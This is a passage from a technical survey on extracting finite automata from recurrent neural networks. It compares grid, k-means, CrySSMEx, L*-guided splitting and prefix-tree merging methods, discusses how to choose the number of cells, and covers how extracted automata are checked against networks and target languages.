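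Raising q, the number of equal intervals for each hidden unit, does not always refine the grid. Hidden values of 0.45 and 0.55 fall into different intervals at q = 2, where the cut is at 0.5, but into the same interval at q = 3, where the cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3. The new grid keeps all the old cuts only if the new q is a multiple of the old one. The extracted automaton can therefore get worse when q rises by one.

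Omlin and Giles extracted automata from one network at q = 3, 6 and 8 and minimized them. All three classified the 1000 training strings correctly, but only the one at q = 3 was the DFA that had generated the strings, and the other two made errors on new strings. Because 6 is a multiple of 3, every cell at q = 6 lies inside a cell at q = 3. If each cell at q = 3 contained only hidden states from which the network gives the same answers, the same would be true at q = 6, and both automata would match the network and therefore each other. They differ, so some cell at q = 3, the partition that produced the correct DFA, must contain hidden states from which the network gives different answers.

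### The smallest consistent automaton

To find out how often a coarse grid does better, Omlin and Giles listed 1000 strings from a random ten-state language, shortest first, alternating between accepted and rejected strings. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on the whole list, and 25 more on each of its first 700, 300, 100 and 50 strings. From every network they extracted an automaton at each q from 2 to 10, and discarded those that misclassified a training string. Some automata at q = 2 and q = 3 failed this test. They then compared the smallest consistent DFA from each network with the other consistent ones. The table shows average error rates on 1000 random strings of 1000 symbols:

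| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent DFA | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 300 or more training strings, the larger automata made almost as many errors as the networks. This is what one would expect if finer grids copied the networks' mistakes, but the errors could also have fallen on different strings. The error rates differed more on strings of up to 15 symbols, where networks trained on 1000 strings had an error rate of 0.84%, compared with 0.18% for the larger automata and 0.01% for the smallest ones.

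From these results, Omlin and Giles derive a rule for choosing q, which is to extract automata at q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first one that classifies every training string correctly. The rule needs no separate test strings, so the network can train on all the data. It also tries the coarsest grids first, which usually take the least computation to search. For the two-unit network, if the training set contains a string with 000, the rule rejects the automaton at q = 2 and stops at q = 3. Otherwise, it keeps the q = 2 automaton, which accepts everything.

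The researchers justify the rule by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and by their intuition that large automata overfit, meaning that they fit the training strings without capturing the underlying rule. Counting automata gives this some support. A ten-state DFA over two symbols has 20 table entries with ten options each, and ten accept or reject labels, so there are at most about 10²³ such automata. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to label 1000 strings. Ten-state DFAs can produce only a tiny fraction of these labellings, so a ten-state DFA that fits all 1000 strings has probably captured the underlying rule. Fifty strings have only about 10¹⁵ labellings, fewer than there are ten-state automata, so fitting them is much weaker evidence.

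This is probably why the advantage vanished with 50 training strings. Small samples can also leave several automata tied for smallest. Suppose the training set for the "no 000" language contains all 15 strings of up to three symbols. A DFA needs at least four states to fit them, but the correct DFA is not the only four-state DFA that does. If we change the correct DFA so that D moves to A on 1, it still classifies all 15 strings correctly but wrongly accepts 0001.

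Omlin and Giles call their rule a conjecture, and they tested it on one ten-state language with networks of one size. If any value of q gives a consistent automaton, there is a smallest such q. The automaton at this q had the fewest states in all their experiments, but nothing guarantees this. "Fewest" here means fewest among the automata extracted from one network, because there is no known efficient way to find the smallest DFA that fits a set of strings in general.

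Their averages don't fully support their conclusion that the smallest consistent DFA always did better than the network and the other DFAs. With 50 training strings, the other consistent DFAs had slightly lower error rates than the smallest on all three sets of test strings, although the confidence intervals overlap. With 100 training strings, the networks erred on 38.09% of the strings of up to 15 symbols and the smallest DFAs on 38.19%. The evidence that the smallest DFA does better comes from networks that had already learned most of the language.

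### Raising the number of clusters

Wang and colleagues similarly varied K for the Tomita languages. For each language, they trained ten second-order networks from random initial hidden vectors until the networks made no errors on the test strings, which were 3 to 15 symbols long. They then ran k-means on each network with every K from 3 to 15, which gives 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as correct if the extracted automaton classified every test string correctly.

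On average, 75% of the extractions were correct. The rate was 100% for language 1, whose DFA has two states, and 50% for language 3. Below K = 8, accuracy was low and varied widely between networks for every language except 1 and 2. For larger K, it was high and varied much less.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for language 3 to the extra states that enforce the minimum string length, because a sweep that starts at K = 3 begins with too few clusters for them. If a correct automaton for language 3 needs six states, this explains only the failures at K = 3, 4 and 5, which are 3 of the 13 values, or 23% of the extractions. The remaining failures, 27% of the extractions, had enough clusters, but the clusters were in the wrong places.

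The 75% average depends heavily on the range of K. With the same networks, starting the sweep at K = 8 would have made it much higher, and including K = 1 and K = 2 would have lowered it. Setting K to 15 should give better results than the average.

Network size also matters. For language 3, Wang and colleagues found that larger networks gave the correct DFA over a wider range of K, which they interpret as a sign that networks with more hidden units separate their states more clearly. In contrast, Cleeremans and colleagues had found that groups matching the states one to one appeared only when hidden units were scarce. These findings are compatible, since a large network may spread each state over several clumps, making the groups harder to recognize by eye, and still leave wide gaps between clumps of different states, which is all that extraction needs.

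K may have to be larger still for the automaton to agree with the network. In their later study of verification, Wang and colleagues mislabeled four training strings before training several types of network, so that the networks would make mistakes for the automata to copy. At K = 20, automata from second-order networks agreed with them on at least 99% of the test strings for languages 3, 4 and 7. Automata from multiplicative integration networks, which replace the second-order weights with a cheaper approximation, agreed on only 69% for language 4 and 40% for language 7. Agreement for the multiplicative integration networks rose as K went from 6 to 30. These figures come from a single run, but they show that 20 clusters can be too few even for a language that needs only four or five states.

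### How many clusters per state?

Muškardin and colleagues used more varied languages to test how far K has to exceed the number of states. They ran k-means on 1350 networks with at least 80% accuracy, trained on 59 regular languages whose smallest automata had up to 12 states. They set K relative to n, the number of states in the smallest automaton, and called a clustering perfect if no cluster contained vectors from two different states of that automaton. They also measured each cluster's ambiguity, which is 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if it mixes all states equally. The averages below give larger clusters more weight.

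| Number of clusters K | Perfect clusterings, of 1350 | Average ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | 42 | 0.428 |
| n | 49 | 0.395 |
| n + 1 | 68 | 0.356 |
| 2n | 209 | 0.200 |
| 4n | 432 | 0.068 |
| 6n | 629 | 0.032 |
| 8n | 783 | 0.018 |

With K set to the true number of states, n, k-means produced a perfect clustering for fewer than 4% of the networks, and with K = 8n it did so for only 58%. With K = n − 1, at least one cluster must contain vectors from two states if the recorded strings reach all n. The 42 perfect clusterings in that row presumably occurred because the recorded strings did not reach every state.

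Some of these networks may need so many clusters because their hidden vectors record the last transition as well as the current state. Muškardin and colleagues tested this with the networks they had built from automata, which have one clump of hidden vectors per transition. They added noise to the weights and trained the networks until they were accurate again. Of the 95 networks, 40% had a perfect clustering at K = 2n, 75% at 4n and 95% at 6n. A DFA with n states and m symbols has m × n transitions. Of the 34 DFAs, 38% had two symbols, 71% had at most four, and all had at most six. The success rates are close to these shares, which suggests that k-means usually succeeded once it had one cluster per transition.

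Networks trained from scratch did worse at the same K, so their hidden vectors are less tightly clustered. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, however, a network without hand-set weights formed eight compact clusters of hidden states when trained on language 3 with noise in its hidden units. The transitions between these clusters gave an automaton with eight states, which minimization reduced to the correct five.

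Increasing the number of clusters further makes a perfect clustering easier to reach but less useful. Muškardin and colleagues also tried mean shift, which finds dense regions without being told how many to look for. At its finest setting, it gave a perfect clustering for 1331 of the 1350 networks, but it used 391 clusters on average and up to 1448 for about 2500 vectors. If every vector had its own cluster, the clustering would be perfect by definition. The researchers say that this result weakens the evidence for clustering, since the clusters often hardly group anything. A transition table with 391 states and six symbols has 2346 entries, nearly as many as there were vectors to fill them, so most entries would rest on one observed move or none.

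### The silhouette score

All these experiments used languages with a known automaton. Without one, a common way to judge a clustering is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each vector h, let a(h) be its average distance to the other vectors in its cluster, and let b(h) be its average distance to the vectors in the nearest other cluster. The vector's score is

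$$s(h) = \frac{b(h) - a(h)}{\max\big(a(h),\, b(h)\big)}.$$

A score near 1 means the vector is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means another cluster is closer. A vector alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The score of the clustering is the average over all vectors.

Wang and colleagues plotted this score against K for the Tomita languages. Scores were poor and varied widely below K = 6, and hardly changed for larger K. The researchers explain that once k-means has found the main groups, additional clusters contain only a few outliers, which barely affect the average. A poor score can therefore indicate that K is too small, but the score gives no clear upper limit on K. Wang and colleagues used the score to assess how well the networks separated their states, not to choose K.

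The score has a more basic limitation, because it depends only on distances. The six values 0.05, 0.08, 0.45, 0.52, 0.93 and 0.95 from the section on clustering show this. With the best k-means division for each K, the scores are:

| K | Clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the four lowest values; the two highest | 0.65 |
| 3 | three pairs | 0.90 |
| 4 | the low pair; 0.45; 0.52; the high pair | 0.62 |

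Choosing the highest score gives K = 3, which is right if the six values come from three states of an automaton. But they could also come from the one-unit network whose two classes meet at 0.5, and then K = 3 puts hidden states from both classes in one cell. K = 2 does the same, even though the correct automaton has two states. Only K = 4 keeps the classes apart, although it has the lowest score of the three, and minimization then merges its four cells into two states.

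### Choosing q or K without knowing the answer

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the number of cells. They differ mainly in what they compare the automaton with:

| Rule | What it favours | Likely to pick too few cells when | Likely to pick too many cells when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and most frequent DFA over many runs | simplicity and repeatability | coarse partitions often merge the same classes | every partition gives a different automaton |
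| First consistent DFA as q rises | simplicity, given the training labels | the training strings do not separate all the states | the coarse grids have badly placed cuts |
| Smallest K with over 99% agreement | agreement with the network | the validation strings rarely test a distinction | the network makes many mistakes |
| Best DFA on validation strings | accuracy on the target language | the validation strings rarely test a distinction | several sizes score equally well |
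| Large fixed K, then minimization | few merged classes | the network has more clumps than K | the strings are too few to fill the table |

Giles and colleagues guessed their unknown ten-state language by choosing the most frequent DFA. This worked because the correct DFA came up four times and no other automaton came up twice. The rule can fail because a one-state automaton is so small that badly placed cuts can produce it repeatedly. Checking the chosen DFA against the training strings removes most such cases.

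The rule from *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* can select a different automaton from Omlin and Giles's rule, because it selects for agreement with the network. In the experiment with 1000 training strings, the networks erred on 4.59% of the strings of 1000 symbols and the smallest consistent DFAs on 0.02%. The two must disagree on at least 4.57% of these strings on average, so a rule that requires 99% agreement on them would usually reject an automaton that is almost perfect for the language. The choice also depends on the length of the validation strings. On strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks' error rate was only 0.84%, so the same automaton could pass.

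A threshold of 99% is also a weak test if nearly all validation strings have the same answer. On random strings of 100 symbols, an automaton that rejects everything agrees more than 99.9% of the time with a network that correctly accepts only strings without 000. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids this problem by using equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, and its method produced perfect automata for two small binary languages.

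On a third language, a simplified grammar of English word categories, the automaton was 99.6% accurate. It accepted sentences with a repeated article, such as "The the boy stands". The paper treats this as a mistake of the network, although the network had reached 100% accuracy on its data. The mistake could instead come from the rule for selecting K. The paper generated its ungrammatical sentences by drawing words at random from the vocabulary, so sentences with only one small error were probably rare. A K that merged the states before and after the first article could therefore still have passed the 99% threshold. Running the network on "The the boy stands" would show which explanation is correct.

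Dave and colleagues extracted five DFAs from each network with increasing numbers of clusters, minimized them, and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation strings. For language 5, whose smallest DFA has four states, the selected automata had fewer than ten states for most random initializations. L*, which builds an automaton by querying the network and adds states when the two disagree, sometimes produced automata with more than 200 states. The researchers take this as evidence that clustering is more stable. Part of the difference follows from the methods themselves, because k-means cannot return more states than clusters and L* has no such limit.

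Dave and colleagues also stopped training some networks at about 85% validation accuracy. The clustering methods still extracted fairly stable automata from them, while L* produced automata with more than 100 states for languages 5 and 6. A method that tries to match such a network has to reproduce its mistakes, which may take many states. Selecting by accuracy on the validation labels favours whichever of the five automata reproduces the fewest of the network's mistakes. This helps recover the language but makes the automaton a poor guide to where the network goes wrong.

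## Can the partition be corrected when it produces conflicts?

When an automaton built on a grid or k-means clusters turns out badly, the usual remedy is to start again with another q or K, which redraws cells everywhere, including where the old ones worked. Several methods instead use transition conflicts to correct the partition during extraction, since a conflict shows which cell and symbol are involved.

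A conflict can be corrected by splitting the cell if it mixes hidden states that behave differently, or by merging its destination cells if they represent the same state. The conflict alone doesn't show which correction is needed.

### Moving the boundaries between peaks

In 1991, the year of the first grid searches, Watrous and Kuhn described a method that gives each hidden unit its own intervals. They run the network on a set of strings, draw a histogram of each unit's values, and place a boundary halfway between neighbouring peaks. A cell is then a combination of intervals, one per unit, as in a grid with uneven spacing. The method reads the strings symbol by symbol, fills in the transition table, and changes the boundaries in two situations:

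- If a cell leads to two different cells on the same symbol, the method moves or removes boundaries until the two destinations are one cell.
- If strings that end in the same cell get different answers from the network, it moves or inserts boundaries until that cell is divided.

After either change, it starts again with an empty table. An output of at least 0.9 means "accept", an output of at most 0.1 means "reject", and anything in between means "uncertain".

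The rule for transition conflicts always treats the destinations as duplicates, which can be wrong. In the three-cell partition of the two-unit network, one cell holds the hidden states of both B and C, and on a 0 it leads both to itself and to the cell for D. Merging these destinations puts B, C and D in one cell. The strings 00 and 000 now end in that cell but have different answers, so the method has to divide it. If the new boundary only separates D from B and C, the original conflict returns. The procedure succeeds only if it also happens to separate B from C, and Watrous and Kuhn leave open how to choose the boundary. A boundary on one unit also runs through the whole state space, so moving it to repair one cell can change others.

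For most of their networks, Watrous and Kuhn used a shortcut without histograms. It keeps a list of reference vectors, each of which stands for a state. A hidden vector belongs to a reference vector if every unit's value is within some tolerance of it, and otherwise joins the list as a new reference vector. Raising the tolerance merges states and lowering it divides them. They report these results for networks with three hidden units:

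| Tomita language | Network's accuracy up to length 10 | Tolerance | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | correct and minimal |
| 1 | 100% | 0.06 | correct, with extra states |
| 1 | 67% | 0.0003 | one state wrongly accepting |
| 2 | 100% | 0.0022 | correct, with extra states |
| 2 | 100% | 0.00001 | correct and minimal |

The tolerances differ by a factor of 10,000, even though all these languages need only two or three states. No single tolerance chosen in advance would have suited every network. The network with the smallest tolerance seems to have kept two different states so close together that a grid of any reasonable size would not have separated them.

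For the "no 000" language, Watrous and Kuhn used histograms to set the partition. When they counted every distinct value as a peak, the automaton was correct but had extra states, and a coarser partition gave the minimal one. In total, five networks correctly classified every string up to length 10, and all five yielded a correct automaton. One of these networks still failed on a string of 100 ones because its hidden units began to oscillate after about 30 symbols, so its automaton was more accurate than the network.

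Watrous and Kuhn say that if no partition removes the conflicts, the network may have no finite-state interpretation. Blair and Pollack's results show that such networks exist, but a failed search could also mean that boundaries on single units can't separate the states, or that the search missed the right boundaries.

### Splitting where the outcome is uncertain

In 2006 Jacobsson proposed CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), which splits the conflicting cell itself and merges duplicates separately. The user supplies a fixed record of the network's steps, each consisting of a hidden state, an input symbol, the output and the next hidden state. The user also decides which outputs count as different, but does not set the number of cells.

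The method starts with the whole state space as one cell, and then repeats the following steps:

1. For each cell and symbol, count how often each output and each next cell occur in the record, and turn the counts into probabilities.
2. Find the cells whose output is uncertain. For each one, choose the symbol on which the output is most uncertain, and label the hidden states that read this symbol with the output that followed.
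3. If a cell's output is certain but its next cell isn't, do the same with the next cell as the label.
4. Split each of these cells so that hidden states with different labels are separated.
5. Merge cells that the record gives no reason to keep apart.

It stops when every cell has one output and one next cell for each symbol. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the network gives output y with probability p(y | c, k) after reading symbol k in cell c, the entropy is

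$$H(c,k) = -\sum_y p(y \mid c,k)\,\log_2 p(y \mid c,k).$$

Entropy is 0 if the output is always the same and 1 if two outputs are equally likely. It determines only which symbol supplies the labels. Every uncertain cell is split in every round, regardless of its entropy.

To split a cell, the method computes the mean of the hidden states with each label and assigns every point in the cell to the nearest mean. K-means assigns points the same way, but here the labels come from the network's behaviour. If some hidden states end up on the wrong side, the method splits again until the labels separate, then joins the pieces that have the same label. A cell can therefore consist of several disconnected regions.

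For example, running the two-unit network on the 16 strings of length four gives 32 steps on each symbol. From the single starting cell, the network rejects after 4 of the 32 steps on 0 and 1 of the 32 on 1, so the entropies are 0.54 and 0.20. The labels come from the steps on 0 because their entropy is higher. On 0, hidden states of A and B are followed by "accept", and those of C and D by "reject".

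| Round | Cells | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| start | {A, B, C, D} | the answer on either symbol |
| 1 | {A, B}, {C, D} | the next cell from {A, B} on 0, and the answer from {C, D} on 1 |
| 2 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | none |

The second round separates A from B by their next cell and C from D by their answer. The method then stops with the correct four-state automaton. On the same 64 steps, k-means with K = 3 had put B and C in the same cluster.

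Merging duplicate states in every round avoids unnecessary splits. If a cell leads to two duplicates of one state, merging them removes the conflict, while splitting the cell would create another duplicate and perhaps a new conflict in a cell that leads to it.

Jacobsson tested CrySSMEx on 100 networks, each with two hidden units, that predicted the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 10. The language isn't regular if n is unlimited. CrySSMEx extracted an eleven-state automaton from every network, and each automaton gave the same outputs as its network on the recorded strings. A grid typically needed at least 40 intervals per unit to produce an automaton that did this, and that automaton had between 25 and 70 states. Some of the difference in size may come from duplicate states, which CrySSMEx merges as it goes.

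The hidden state can also be very large. CrySSMEx took six rounds to extract a 19-state automaton from a network with 1000 hidden units and small random weights. Jacobsson says this was an easy case because small weights make a network's state depend only on its most recent inputs.

The method does not always stop. With only ten strings of each length instead of 200, splits and merges sometimes undid each other, and the same automaton came back every few rounds. When the strings were longer, some networks made errors that depended on the distant past, and their automata seemed to grow without limit. Jacobsson also ran the method on a chaotic system, in which arbitrarily small differences between states grow over time. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of rounds. Later automata predicted the system for longer before making a mistake, but each extra correct prediction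 required more states than the one before.

### Gaps in the record

Merging is difficult when some transitions are missing from the record. Suppose cells X and Y have different outputs on 1, and the record has no transition from cell Z on 1. Z is then compatible with both X and Y, but X and Y are incompatible with each other. Jacobsson's rule merges two cells only if they are compatible with exactly the same set of cells, so Z is not merged with either.

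*Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, uses a looser rule that would merge all three. This rule can collapse the whole automaton, because a cell with no recorded outgoing transitions is compatible with every other cell. That didn't happen in their experiment, where a network with 1000 recurrent units predicted the next word of simple English sentences.

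After one round the automaton had five states, and after two it had seven. Both were small enough to show the network's strategy of predicting "that" after almost every noun. The second also distinguished singular from plural nouns at the start of a sentence. CrySSMEx ran for 38 rounds before it stopped, and the later automata were hard to read. Jacobsson and colleagues explain that when several continuations are grammatical, the network's choice among them can depend on many details, and the method needs many states to reproduce it. A transition that occurs only once in the record counts as much as any other, so a single unusual step can cause a split. CrySSMEx produces an automaton after every round, so the user can stop early and accept a few disagreements.

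### Splitting on the network's own answers

Weiss and colleagues split a cell only after running the network on strings that show the cell contains states from different Nerode classes. They extract the automaton with L*, which always proposes a minimal DFA consistent with the network's outputs so far, and they use the partition to test that DFA.

The test starts with one cell. It explores the network's cells as in a grid search while running the same strings through the proposed DFA, and records which DFA state corresponds to each cell. A conflict occurs when two strings v and w reach the same cell but different DFA states. Because the DFA is minimal, there is some continuation z for which it accepts one of vz and wz and rejects the other. The test then runs the network on vz and wz. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either string, the proposed DFA is wrong, and the test returns that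 string to L* as a counterexample. If the network agrees with the DFA on both, it also accepts only one of them, so the hidden states after v and w belong to different classes and the cell has to be split.

Suppose L* has proposed the correct DFA for the "no 000" language. The initial vector (1, 0) corresponds to state A. Reading a 0 leads to (0.953, 0.378), which is in the same cell but corresponds to state B. Like the DFA, the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the continuation 00 distinguishes the two vectors and they need different cells.

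Weiss and colleagues split the cell with a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two sets of points. They use a version that allows curved boundaries and train it to separate the new vector from the vectors that reached the cell earlier. Each split adds exactly one cell. If the classifier separates only some of the earlier vectors from the new one, later conflicts can trigger further splits.

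The exception is the initial split, which deliberately creates many cells from little evidence. It selects the units, usually about ten, on which the new vector differs most from the mean of the earlier vectors, and cuts each unit halfway between the two values. Ten cuts give up to 1024 cells. Without this step, a very small partition could agree with a very small, wrong DFA, and the extraction would end there. In the two-unit example, the cuts fall at about 0.98 on S₁ and 0.19 on S₂, which separates A from the other three states. Two ordinary splits then separate B from C and C from D.

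This procedure never splits a cell because of a harmless conflict, since duplicates lead to the same outputs after every continuation. Weiss and colleagues tested it on nine of the gated networks for which the grid search had not finished, all trained on ten-state languages. Eight of the extracted automata had ten or eleven states, and one had 155. The automata agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average on random strings of up to 1000 symbols.

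Weiss and colleagues return the automaton that L* proposed because they found the one built on the cells often less accurate. Even when the two automata match, the network may differ from both on an untested string. For networks with complicated behaviour, extraction becomes very slow and the automata very large, and Weiss and colleagues attribute both problems to L*.

### Starting with one state per prefix

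Other methods start with too many states and merge them. Merrill and Tsilivis build a prefix tree from recorded strings, as Alquézar and Sanfeliu did. According to *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025), Merrill and Tsilivis merge two nodes only if the hidden states attached to them are at most a chosen distance d apart. Alquézar and Sanfeliu needed no such threshold because the training labels stopped the merging. AdaAX (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022) starts with small sets of hidden states that belong to patterns in the data and merges those.

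Slimi and colleagues extend the prefix tree to real-valued inputs, which have infinitely many possible symbols. The user divides the inputs into classes, for example negative numbers and the rest. Each edge stores the range of inputs seen on it, and each node stores the smallest box that contains its hidden states. If two recorded sequences map to the same sequence of classes but get different answers, the classes are too coarse, and the user has to try finer ones.

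Two nodes p and q with the same accept or reject label have the score

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{m_p \cdot m_q}{\lVert m_p\rVert\,\lVert m_q\rVert},$$

where m_p and m_q are the centres of their boxes. The score is 0 if the centres lie in the same direction from the origin, and rises as the angle between them grows. If only one of the nodes is accepting, the score is 2, the maximum. The method merges pairs until no score is below d.

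In the two-unit network, hidden states of the same class have scores below 0.01, and the closest accepting classes, A and B, have a score of about 0.07. Any d between these values gives the four correct states. With d = 0.08, A and B merge, and the merged state leads both to itself and to C on a 0. The automaton is then nondeterministic and accepts every string, as in the earlier example with the merged cell.

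False acceptances should be expected from this method, because merging can add strings that the network rejects. Merging never makes the automaton reject a recorded string that the network accepts, so false rejections come from strings missing from the record. Slimi and colleagues report no errors of either kind on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages. Their automata had 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states, the same as the smallest DFAs without their dead states. Versions of the languages over numbers between −10 and 10 gave automata of the same sizes, also without errors. These results replace earlier ones that were affected by mistakes in the merging code and in training. They cover only small languages on which the networks were almost perfect, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to find a good d elsewhere.

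### Merging that happens during training

In some networks, training itself merges the states. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied the streaming parity task, in which a network reads 0s and 1s and must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A two-state automaton solves it. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten symbols. After every pass through the training data, they extracted an automaton by treating each distinct hidden vector as a state.

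The automaton had few states at first because the initial weights were small. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network started to answer correctly on strings far longer than any in training. Van Rossem and Saxe tested lengths up to 10,000.

They explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings should get the same answers from now on, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Moving the other string's hidden vector toward the first also moves its output toward the correct answer, so training tends to pull the vectors together. To make this precise, they model two nearby hidden vectors in a network flexible enough to change its outputs freely near them. At the end of training, the squared distance between the vectors is

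$$\lVert dh\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B^2}.$$

B is zero only if the two strings have the same target outputs after every continuation in the training data. If they don't, the distance stays above zero and the vectors never merge. If B is zero, the distance becomes zero when A is negative, which happens when the vectors start close together and the data contain many continuations. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that A is negative if

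$$N \cdot G^{\,n-m} > C.$$

N is the number of continuations in the data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G, which is less than 1, is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each symbol, and C is an unknown constant. Longer strings merge more easily, so short strings can keep duplicate states.

All 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged in the experiment agreed on every future output, as the model predicts. The model leaves out interactions among more than two vectors, and one simple task doesn't show how common merging is. Where merging does happen, extraction is easy because hidden states of the same class end up at the same point, not just near one another.

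Van Rossem and Saxe also argue that a finite learned automaton must be correct if the training data include all strings no longer than the number of states in the task's automaton. For parity that limit is two symbols, which is too short in general, since an automaton with extra states can be right on every string of up to two symbols and wrong on one of three. Their training strings of up to ten symbols are a much better safeguard. Two automata with k and l states that accept different languages disagree on some string of at most k + l − 2 symbols, so any learned automaton with up to ten states that fits all the training strings is correct for parity.

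### Splitting or merging?

| Method | Starts with | Evidence for a change | Stops when | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watrous and Kuhn | intervals between peaks | conflicting transitions or answers | the recorded strings produce no conflicts | merges destinations when the source cell is at fault |
| CrySSMEx | one cell | uncertain output or next cell | nothing in the record is uncertain | splits for rare steps and may never stop |
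| Weiss and colleagues | one cell | different answers after the same continuation | the cells and the proposed DFA agree | stops too early on a small DFA |
| Prefix-tree merging | one state per prefix | hidden states closer than d | no pair is closer than d | merges different states if d is too large |

Splitting usually takes less computation than merging because it adds cells only when the evidence requires them. Each round of CrySSMEx passes through the record once to find the cells and count the transitions, and splitting takes a few more passes over the affected hidden states. Merging compares pairs of nodes in a prefix tree. For all binary strings up to length 10, the tree has 2047 nodes and about 2.1 million pairs. At length 15 it has 65,535 nodes and about 2.1 billion pairs, not counting the further comparisons each merge requires. This hardly matters for a small sample, and the implementation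 by Slimi and colleagues takes a few seconds.

If stopped early, a splitting method leaves a small automaton that covers all the recorded strings but may give wrong answers, while a merging method leaves a large one that is right on those strings but, like the unfinished grid search, may have no transition for a longer string.

Missing data can make CrySSMEx miss distinctions that merging by distance preserves. Suppose the record for the two-unit network contains only strings without 000. The network accepts at every step, so CrySSMEx finds no uncertainty and stops with one cell that accepts everything. Merging with a d between 0.01 and 0.07 still keeps A, B and C apart, because their hidden states are far enough apart. The only transition missing from these states is the one from C on 0, and sending it to a rejecting sink gives the correct automaton. Merging by distance can therefore preserve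 distinctions that the record never tests, but it just as readily preserves distinctions that don't affect the answers. Weiss and colleagues don't depend on a fixed record because they can run the network on new strings, but their method still has to find the strings that matter.

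## How is an extracted automaton checked?

An extracted automaton needs two checks, one for agreement with the network and one for accuracy on the target language. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls agreement with the network "fidelity" and points out that it conflicts with accuracy when the network makes a mistake. To agree with the network on a string that the network misclassifies, the automaton must misclassify it too.

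Since there are only two possible answers, the automaton and the network disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If e_N and e_A are their error rates on the same strings, the disagreement rate d satisfies

$$|e_N - e_A| \;\le\; d \;\le\; e_N + e_A.$$

If the automaton is perfect, d equals the network's error rate. If the network is perfect, d equals the automaton's.

Both rates can be high for an automaton that is badly wrong. Watrous and Kuhn trained networks on language 1, the strings containing only 1s. One network misclassified two of the 2047 strings up to length ten, the runs of nine and ten 1s. The automaton they extracted from it accepted only runs of fewer than eight 1s. It agrees with the network on 99.95% of the 2047 strings and classifies 99.85% of them correctly, but it rejects every string of eight or more 1s, all of which are in the language.

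Zhou proposes choosing the measure by purpose. Someone who uses a network to infer a language should measure only accuracy, and someone who wants to understand the network should measure only agreement. In the second case, an automaton that is more accurate than the network is undesirable, because it can't show how the network actually works. One can measure agreement on any string by running the network, but measuring accuracy requires correct labels from another source.

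### Comparing two automata

For the Tomita languages, researchers know the true DFA, so a program can check exactly whether an extracted DFA matches it. The program searches breadth-first through the pairs of states that the two automata can reach on the same input, beginning with their start states. If it finds a pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects, the string that led to the first such pair is a shortest string on which the automata differ. If no such pair exists, the automata are equivalent. Two automata with m and n states have at most m × n pairs, so the search is fast.

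For example, the grid search at q = 2 gave a one-state automaton that accepts every string. When the program compares it with the correct DFA for "no 000", it checks four pairs of states and finds the difference at state D, after the string 000.

The shortest difference has at most m + n − 2 symbols, the limit used earlier for the parity automata, and *Remarks on separating words* (2011) shows that this limit is the best possible. Counting pairs alone gives a limit of mn − 1. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) outlines a proof of the m + n − 2 limit that treats the two automata as one with m + n states and applies Moore's minimization. The minimization starts with two blocks and can't end with more blocks than states, so at most m + n − 2 rounds change anything. Round r finds the differences that r further symbols can reveal, so if the start states differ,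 some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols separates them. The example reaches this limit, since 4 + 1 − 2 = 3.

For two four-state automata, the limit is six symbols, so testing all 127 strings up to that length shows whether they are equivalent. For larger automata, testing every string soon becomes impossible. Comparing the 155-state automaton from Weiss and colleagues with its ten-state target this way would require all strings of up to 163 symbols, while the search needs at most 1550 pairs. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) accordingly measures agreement on all strings of up to six symbols separately from equivalence, which it checks against the minimal DFA. Agreement up to length six proves equivalence only if the two automata have at most eight states in total.

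### Comparing an automaton with a network

Neither method works directly on a network, because there is no known limit on how many states its language needs. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide equivalence for first-order recurrent language models with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These models give each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it.

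The proof builds on an older construction in which the hidden units of such a network simulate any computer program step by step. One unit stays at 0 until the program halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera set the output weights so that, while this unit is 0, a string of n a's gets the weight 1/2^(n+1). A one-state probabilistic automaton that continues with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2 gives the same weights, so the network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the program never halts. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

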